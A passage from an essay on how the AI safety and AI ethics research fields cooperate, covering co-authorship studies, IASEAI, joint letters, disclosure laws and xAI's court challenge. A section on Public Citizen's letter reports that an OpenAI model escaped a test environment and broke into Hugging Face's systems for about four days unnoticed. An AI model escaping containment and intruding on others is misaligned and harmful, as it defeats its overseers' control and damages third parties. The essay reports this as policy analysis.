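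They call this connection between the fields extremely fragile, which is true but a little misleading. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the top 5 percent of authors still lay on 86.4 percent of the paths between the two groups. In any large co-authorship network, a few prolific people write with almost everyone, so two groups chosen at random would depend on them for their connection nearly as much as safety and ethics do. Losing those people would hurt cooperation in general, as well as between the fields.

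### Problems with the labels

In the network, 51 percent of authors had used keywords from both lists. The homophily percentages are exactly consistent with counting every author as either safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one of the two groups. They do not describe a rule for doing so, and a different rule might have changed the result.

An author's label also comes from the same papers as the author's links. If Beth and Emil had written two papers together and nothing else, they would have the same label. Under the strict definitions, a pure safety author cannot have co-written a paper with a pure ethics author, because whatever keywords the paper contained, at least one of them would have become mixed. So the method produces some of the 83.1 percent. Shuffling the labels can't show how much, because it removes both this built-in resemblance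 and any real preference for one's own side.

Roytburg and Miller's second network mostly avoids the problem because it links papers that share an author and labels each paper only by its own keywords. Homophily in this network was 71.2 percent, where chance would again give about half. The gap is smaller than in the first network, but the evidence is better. It suggests that a researcher who has written one safety paper will usually write another.

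The keywords are also crude. "AI transparency" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper about company disclosure could fall on either side or in the middle, depending on its wording. "Testing" and "validation" count as safety terms, although an audit for racial bias involves both. In *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) object to the two labels altogether, arguing that a simple binary does not accurately describe how people disagree about AI.

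### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also divided papers into two groups, but they sorted them by source. Their 1,770 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. Safety has no equivalent conferences, so they added 1,397 papers from individual researchers and 35 organisations to an earlier collection of 383.

They distinguish four ways in which people deal with tension between the fields:

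| Mode | What people do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Personal attacks harden the division and put off newcomers |
| Disengagement | Avoid the subject, often in the name of neutrality or technical work | Caricatures of each side go unchallenged |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share conferences and committees but pursue separate agendas | Problems that belong to both fields get lost, and each reinvents the other's ideas |
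| Critical bridging | State the disagreements openly and work together on selected problems | Compromise may weaken rules or give companies cover |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging but see some use in confrontation. An argument can expose assumptions that people on a polite panel would leave unexamined. In the exchange over the pause letter, for example, each side had to explain which harms it thought urgent.

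Safety and ethics researchers can coexist without bridging their fields. If a conference schedules fairness in one room and alignment in another, the programme looks balanced, but nobody has to answer a question from the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want critical bridging through structured debates, joint red teaming and evaluations that both sides design.

### Where the subjects overlap

To find overlaps, one of the two researchers read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy. The researcher did this once with the list for the paper's own field and once with both fields' lists combined. A safety category given to a paper from an ethics conference was evidence of a shared concern. A second reader might have chosen differently, especially for papers that fit several categories.

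The fields often had different reasons for studying the problems they share:

- **Transparency.** Ethics researchers want explanations that people can use, for example to contest a refused loan. Safety researchers want to understand a model's inner workings well enough to monitor and control it. On data, ethics researchers ask where it came from and who owns it, while safety researchers ask how it affects what a model can do or memorise.
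- **Reproducibility.** Both worry that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do, or that test questions have leaked into the training data.
- **Governance.** Both complain of missing standards and poor coordination between countries. Ethics researchers mostly want to establish who is liable for harm, and safety researchers want systems to stay reliable throughout their use.

Each group uses some methods that the other has barely adopted. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing or evaluating it, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor models by reading their chains of thought, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no such work in the ethics papers.

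They also tested whether the fields were converging. They used software to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and compared the lists year by year. The two fields grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers became more like the average ethics paper.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may explain part of the recent increase, because they make scientific prose more uniform. Abstracts polished by a chatbot will look more alike even when the research does not. These tools can't explain much before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A more uniform style should also have pulled ethics papers towards safety papers, so the one-sided movement suggests another cause as well. It may be that both fields now study the same chatbots, which would give them a common vocabulary whatever their aims.

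### How subjects can converge while people stay apart

Researchers in both fields use autoencoders, for instance, programs that help them find patterns in a model's internal activity. A safety researcher might use one to look for the concept of deception, and an ethics researcher might use one to see how the model represents women. They could run nearly the same code on the same model without knowing of each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count this as an overlap, but Roytburg and Miller's network would show no link between the two researchers.

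Researchers have ordinary reasons to stay in their own field. A doctoral student learns from a supervisor's colleagues, applies to the funders those colleagues know and submits to the conferences where they review. Ideas move between fields more easily than researchers do, since anyone can download a paper. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. If they are right, giving researchers shared jobs, grants or deadlines will do more for cooperation than finding another problem the two fields share.

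### What the papers can't show

Neither collection covers all of either field. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints (papers posted online before peer review), partly to avoid counting the same work twice. They also left out journals, company reports and the 2025 proceedings of two of the largest machine learning conferences. Safety researchers often publish through preprints and blogs, so the "safety" half of the network probably includes many academics who work on robust software and few of the people who write letters warning about extinction.

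Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included papers from safety laboratories but no blog posts, and their ethics collection omitted philosophy and law journals. Sorting papers by venue also hides some cooperation. Stephen Casper's paper on auditors' access would normally count as an ethics paper because of where it appeared, even though it has co-authors from safety organisations.

Co-authorship is also a poor guide to political cooperation. Margaret Mitchell backed William Saunders on whistleblowing before the Senate, but co-authorship records would not show that. The academics who link the safe harbor letter, the Transparency Index and California's report did much of that work outside conferences. Two people can also write about benchmarks together and want opposite laws.

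Joint declarations are a form of cooperation that neither study would record. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as do the American Federation of Teachers and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on AI and democratic values. The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures, published a call titled *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*. The call's supporters include Stuart Russell, who works on AI safety, and Alondra Nelson and Lucy Suchman, who study technology's effects on society.

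### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) was set up to bring the two fields together permanently. CDAC Network, a humanitarian body that has joined it, traces the association to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a nonprofit that November. It now has more than 2,000 members. *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), Stellar Moments' summary of the association's first question-and-answer webinar, reports that it had 136 affiliated organisations by January 2026. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is one of them.

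The association's leadership and much of its known funding come from the safety side. Russell is president, and the interim executive director also runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, a safety research group, according to FAR.AI's profile of *Mark Nitzberg*. The association refuses corporate gifts, but the Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and in July 2026 the institute published another for $1.95 million. The association is therefore independent of AI companies but partly dependent on the organisation behind the pause letter, which many ethics advocates distrust.

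This has not kept prominent ethics researchers away. Mitchell, who helped write the reply to the pause letter, sits on the association's community committee with Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, and Sasha Luccioni, who measures AI's environmental costs. Roytburg and Miller cite Luccioni's 2023 talk, "AI is dangerous, but not for the reasons you think", as an example of how open the division had become. Serving on a committee is a modest commitment, but it lasts longer than signing a letter and involves meeting people from the other side.

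The first conference took place in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025. Mitchell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio spoke there. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference Of The International Association* reported that the prominent speakers agreed that nobody should pursue human-level AI without knowing how to control it. Bias was also widely discussed, and participants disagreed about how to measure it. Even so, an attendee from a safety campaign group wrote in Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) that the event had mainly attracted people already committed to AI safety. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action that included binding safety standards and more public money for research.

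The second conference, from 24 to 26 February 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries to UNESCO's headquarters in Paris, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*. The programme covered both safety and ethics. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms, with presentations on a human rights index and on AI and democratic values. The proceedings, published in July, include *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a treaty that would ban research leading towards superintelligence.

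A programme like that could be critical bridging or compartmentalized coexistence, depending on whether people went to each other's sessions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh name the association as an example of a community that might combine both kinds of expertise. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in the same proceedings, praise it too, but note that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want it to organise sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields. They also propose tests that a model could pass only by both resisting jailbreaks and treating different groups fairly.

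The association's policy priorities for 2026, as Stellar Moments reports them, combine the concerns of both camps. Russell and his colleagues wanted people to have a right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and privacy for their conversations with chatbots. They sought limits on autonomous weapons and on products that make children emotionally dependent. They also wanted developers to prove before release that a model would not copy itself, impersonate people or give advice on biological weapons.

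Most of these demands concern particular harms, so they go further than a procedural agreement would. Each camp gets some of what it wants and has to support items that matter more to the other. The right to know is the closest to the disclosure both groups have asked of companies. Helen McElhinney, who runs CDAC Network, chairs a working group on that right. The reported list does not include whistleblower protection or access for outside researchers.

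## Where the cases agree and where the two groups part

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is unusual because people from both camps have stayed in it for longer than a single campaign. The table compares it with the other main cases. The last column shows whether the same people or groups acted together on AI again.

| Case | Demand | Who started it | Who joined | What they won | Together again? |
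|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from 2018 | Disclosure | AI ethics researchers, then university researchers | An alignment researcher, as a reviewer | System cards and more voluntary disclosure | Yes, the university researchers |
| Departures from Google, 2020–21 | Whistleblower protection | Google employees | A federal security commission, separately | No new law for AI researchers | No known joint action |
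| Local Law 144, from 2023 | Audits for bias | New York City, after ethics researchers' own audits | No known safety group | Compulsory audits with weak enforcement | No known joint action |
| Safe harbor letter, 2024 | Researcher access | University researchers | Ethics and security researchers, artists, later a safety institute | A wider promise from OpenAI and a model text from HackerOne | Yes, in 2025 |
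| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | Whistleblower protection | OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff, past and present | Margaret Mitchell, at a Senate hearing | Publicity, but no law | No known joint action |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, from 2024 | A joint agenda | Stuart Russell and colleagues | Ethics researchers, including Mitchell | A permanent association | Yes, at two conferences and in court |
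| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from 2025 | Whistleblower protection | Senator Chuck Grassley | Whistleblowing, safety, labour and civil-rights groups | No law by early December 2026 | Yes, five groups in 2026 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Disclosure and whistleblower protection | State legislators, with three sponsoring groups in California | In California, safety groups, unions, privacy and children's groups | Two laws, mainly about catastrophe | Yes, several groups in 2026 |
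| METR's reviews and Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Audits of frontier developers | METR and Anthropic; Illinois legislators | Legislators of both parties | Annual audits from 2028 | No known joint action |
| OpenAI's dismissals, October 2026 | Freedom to talk to evaluators | Three safety researchers | Progressive politicians and whistleblower advocates | No public concession by early December | Only one whistleblower advocate, in an earlier case |

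Campaigns usually started on one side, and the other side then supplied a reviewer, a witness or a few signatures. Ethics researchers produced the first model cards and bias audits, while employees worried about advanced AI wrote the "Right to Warn" letter. University researchers and whistleblower organisations, many of whom belong to neither camp, did much to bring the two together. In these cases, no leading safety organisation drafted a demand with a leading ethics organisation from the start.

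Of the three demands, disclosure has made the most progress and access for outside researchers the least. California and New York now have disclosure laws for frontier developers, but no American law gives an uninvited researcher a right to test those developers' models. One likely reason is that a company writes its own disclosures, while an outside tester may publish something the company would have left out.

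Repeated cooperation has mostly concerned legislation, and much of it has been defensive. In 2025 Encode led five open letters in six weeks against the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. By its count, the letters represented the views of more than 150 organisations. In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project and 13 other groups, working on children's safety, disability rights, technology companies and AI safety, urged Democrats in Congress to disavow Leading the Future, a political committee that wants federal law to override state AI laws (*COALITION LETTER*, 2026). Arnold and Toner had argued that the two groups face a common opponent, and a shared threat to state laws seems to unite them more easily than a new proposal does.

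Individuals have had less help from across the divide, partly because the facts of a dismissal are usually secret.

The table probably makes the two groups look more cooperative than they are, because it covers only demands that both could support. A list of their campaigns on facial recognition and superintelligence would include far fewer joint efforts.

### Public Citizen's letter to Congress

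In July 2026 a consumer group took up an incident that might have seemed a matter for AI safety advocates. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), an open letter, asks Congress to investigate how an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into another company's systems. According to the letter, the model was active outside its test environment for about four days, and OpenAI did not notice the intrusion for a week. The signatories wanted Congress to consider stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight of how companies develop and test frontier models, and they wanted states to remain free to adopt stricter rules.

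More than 40 organisations signed, many of them environmental groups. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, signed alongside Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI. So did the Black Voters Matter Fund, the Autistic Women & Nonbinary Network, an association of voice actors, and Humane Intelligence, the AI testing company that Rumman Chowdhury founded.

None of the signatories had to change their views to sign. A safety advocate could see the break-in as a small loss of control and a sign that larger ones could follow, while a consumer advocate could see it as harm done to another business by a company's badly supervised test. The letter does not mention extinction, and its main requests, for an investigation and independent oversight, are procedural.

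This convergence did not require a formal alliance, and the signatories did not announce a joint organisation or a continuing programme. Other AI policy, safety and research leaders wrote separately to the Trump administration to ask for an investigation of the same incident with help from independent auditors, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* described the signatories of the letter to Congress as public-interest and left-leaning groups, and suggested that a Republican Congress might not act on their advice.

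On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders. Ten of the 20, counting affiliates, had already signed Public Citizen's letter. The other ten included Consumer Reports and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Daniel Kokotajlo signed as an individual. Five groups signed both letters and the June 2025 letter supporting Grassley's whistleblower bill: Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress, Encode, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project.

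The September letter was closer to the safety camp's position. Its signatories described the risks of the most advanced systems as "catastrophic and plausibly existential", and listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved attention but were outside their minimum demands. Humane Intelligence, the Black Voters Matter Fund and the environmental groups did not sign, though the organisers may never have asked them. Still, the groups that kept taking part worked on AI safety, consumer protection or the power of technology companies. The best-known organisations that study algorithmic discrimination were not among them.

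### Whose version became law

Each shared demand has at least two versions, and a law that satisfies one group may do little for the other.

| Demand | Version of most use to ethics advocates | Version of most use to safety advocates | What legislators adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Training data and the treatment of data workers | Tests for dangerous abilities, safeguards and incidents | California has a law for data and another for catastrophic risk; neither covers data workers' pay |
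| Whistleblower protection | Reports of any serious harm, including unfairness that breaks no law | Reports of danger that breaks no law | SB 53 protects some warnings of catastrophe; Grassley's broader bill has not passed |
| Audits | Effects on people, such as selection rates by race | Misuse and loss of control | New York City requires bias audits; Illinois will require audits of compliance with its frontier law |
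| Researcher access | Open to anyone acting in good faith | Deep access for a few chosen evaluators | No general right in the United States; the EU gives vetted researchers access to platform data |

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. The details that developers of generative AI must publish include the general sources of the data, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026, *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*).

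Training data disclosure is closer to what ethics advocates asked for, but safety advocates can use it too. The Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against a model's misuse for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed that data. SB 53 is less useful to ethics advocates, because its definition of catastrophe leaves out discrimination. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, which matters to people who worry about surveillance.

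California's legislators, not safety advocates, were responsible for the narrow whistleblower protection in SB 53. The "Right to Warn" signatories had asked for protection for "risk-related" concerns without limiting them to catastrophes. The legislators chose the narrower threshold and later, under pressure from opponents, removed contractors from the protection. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the test in Grassley's bill, a "substantial and specific" danger, and point out that courts have not read this phrase as requiring employees to wait for a catastrophe. Ethics advocates would need an even broader test, because a biased but legal decision may not endanger anyone's health or safety.

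Each group has part of a good audit law. New York City's law has a numerical measure of bias, and Illinois's has stronger rules about auditors' independence and access.

The two groups also need different kinds of access. An artist with an ordinary account can discover that an image generator copies films, but prompting would not reveal how OpenAI's model reached Hugging Face. Investigators needed internal records for that, and OpenAI chose who saw them. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar objected that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" did not amount to public release. The investigators could not see all of the models' output and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. Publishing everything would let anyone check their conclusions, but attackers might also learn from it how the model broke in.

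Safety advocates got more of their issues into the recent state laws on frontier models. Ethics advocates did better in New York City's hiring law, California's data law and Europe. Companies did better than either group on how strict the rules are. Large developers in California write the safety frameworks they must follow, and employers in New York City decide whether the audit law covers their software.

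### Does procedure take the place of limits?

Some ethics scholars think companies could meet these demands and remain as powerful as before. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) argues that audits, impact assessments and access to data are displacing "bright-line rules", which forbid a practice outright. A company can treat an audit as a routine expense and keep selling the same product. Auditors check whether a system works as intended but seldom ask whether anyone should use it at all.

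The institute also objects that if legislators rely on outsiders to find harm, researchers and the communities that AI has hurt, who have little money, must police very rich companies. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the same complaint about Senator Chuck Schumer's plans for AI regulation, calling the emphasis on audits "a fairly weak foundation". A company that controls access to its data can also decide who counts as a researcher, or block publication of a finding by claiming it is a trade secret.

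Later events support some of this. Employers in New York City can obey the audit law while publishing evidence of severe bias. In 2024 California's legislators tried to forbid the release of dangerous models through SB 1047, and a year later they settled for disclosure. But disclosure was not the reason SB 1047 failed. Its supporters accepted disclosure as a compromise after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

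Procedure can also help people win limits on AI. The Gender Shades audit, for example, gave campaigners evidence against police use of facial recognition. Encode, the Secure AI Project and the Future of Life Institute all supported SB 53, a disclosure law, and a year after it passed they signed the September letter also asking for binding federal safety standards.

The AI Now Institute supports some procedural demands, including legal protection for good-faith researchers, and considers greater visibility into data valuable. It prefers general audits to be replaced by inspections in which a regulator looks for a breach of a clear rule, as when Australia's competition authority examined the algorithm of Trivago, a travel website. This suggests judging any procedural law by which official can act when someone finds a serious problem, and under what rule. Local Law 144 does badly by that standard.

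### Do coalitions weaken the case for safety?

Some safety advocates worry that allies will make them less candid. Suppose a researcher believes a model may learn to deceive its developers, but her allies find the idea absurd. She might call the problem "unreliable software" to avoid an argument. Legislators would then write rules about software errors, and she might eventually stop testing her own belief against criticism. Shared wording can also hide a disagreement, as when coalition members all say that "evaluations matter" but want entirely different evaluations.

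The joint letters give this worry only limited support. Public Citizen, Common Cause and Consumer Reports signed the September letter, which warned of existential risk, so safety advocates did not have to hide their reasons. During the SB 53 campaign, technology-equity groups had signed a joint letter that did not mention discrimination. On this evidence, the ethics side has had to leave out more. Public Citizen's letter did not mention extinction, but each signatory could publish its own reasons for wanting an investigation. Working with critics may also improve safety advocates' reasoning, since people who already agree are less likely to notice a weak argument.

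Safety advocates raise a more serious objection, that disclosure is too weak for the danger. If a model could help someone kill millions of people, publishing that fact does not prevent the developer from releasing the model. The September signatories told the Senate that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding standards. They wanted the government to set those standards and require independent audits. The Hugging Face incident strengthens their argument, because SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report it.

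Disclosure is still useful because regulators cannot set sensible limits without knowing what models can do. In its analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a description of an "evidence dilemma", in which rules based on little evidence may prove useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to act. Compulsory disclosure and incident reports can shorten the wait, but they cannot stop a dangerous release in the meantime.

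The AI Now Institute and the September signatories therefore make much the same complaint, that companies which only have to report can carry on as before. But they are likely to disagree about what to forbid. For example, FedScoop reported that after the Hugging Face incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill requiring developers to build "kill switches" for shutting their models down quickly. That might reassure someone who fears losing control of AI, but it would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased model.

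### Trade secrets, compelled speech and cost

Companies have challenged disclosure in court as well as in legislatures. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that its datasets were valuable because they were not public, and that the state could not force it to speak about them.

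The trade-secret argument has some force against a law that requires companies to disclose full datasets or code, but AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary. According to CAIDP, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published disclosures under it, which suggests that a company can comply and still compete. A broad right to secrecy would also protect companies that hide known dangers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited a comparison that California's expert working group had made with the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

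The compelled-speech argument is harder to answer. The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that make a company speak as well as laws that silence it. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that courts use:

- **Strict scrutiny.** The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive this.
- **The *Central Hudson* test.** This applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
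- **The *Zauderer* test.** This applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They need only a reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and must not be unduly burdensome. Most laws survive.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models on the market, and he applied the *Central Hudson* test. But he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

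The outcome matters to both groups because courts treat facts and opinions differently. A law that requires a developer to list its data sources is more likely to survive a court challenge than one that requires it to rate its model's bias, since a rating makes the company give an opinion on a disputed subject. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a law that required online services to report on their products' risks to children. A duty to assess catastrophic risk could face a similar challenge. SB 53 is probably easier to defend than a law that dictates the assessment, because it mostly makes developers publish their own policies and findings.

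Safety and ethics arguments support the same side in this case. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reported that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI had joined CAIDP and AI researchers in a brief defending the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed another brief, which compares the disclosures to ingredient labels (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2026). In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, people behind one of the briefs cited a lawsuit over hiring software and argued that buyers need the information to choose safer products. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* is perhaps the most useful reply to xAI because it comes from a free-speech organisation. The institute's lawyers argued that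 governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

Industry's argument about cost is weaker, at least against SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told California's legislators that having to plan for every conceivable misuse would burden start-ups. In the same statement, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced, it also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was not in the final bill. SB 53 reserves its main duties for large developers, many of which, according to Anthropic, already followed the practices it requires. The cost argument would be stronger against a law that required every small business to audit its hiring software.

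*Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Chamber of Progress was itself calling on the next Congress to set such standards. A national standard could give safety and ethics advocates rules that no state can impose alone. It could also override the state laws they already have, which the September signatories asked the Senate to preserve.
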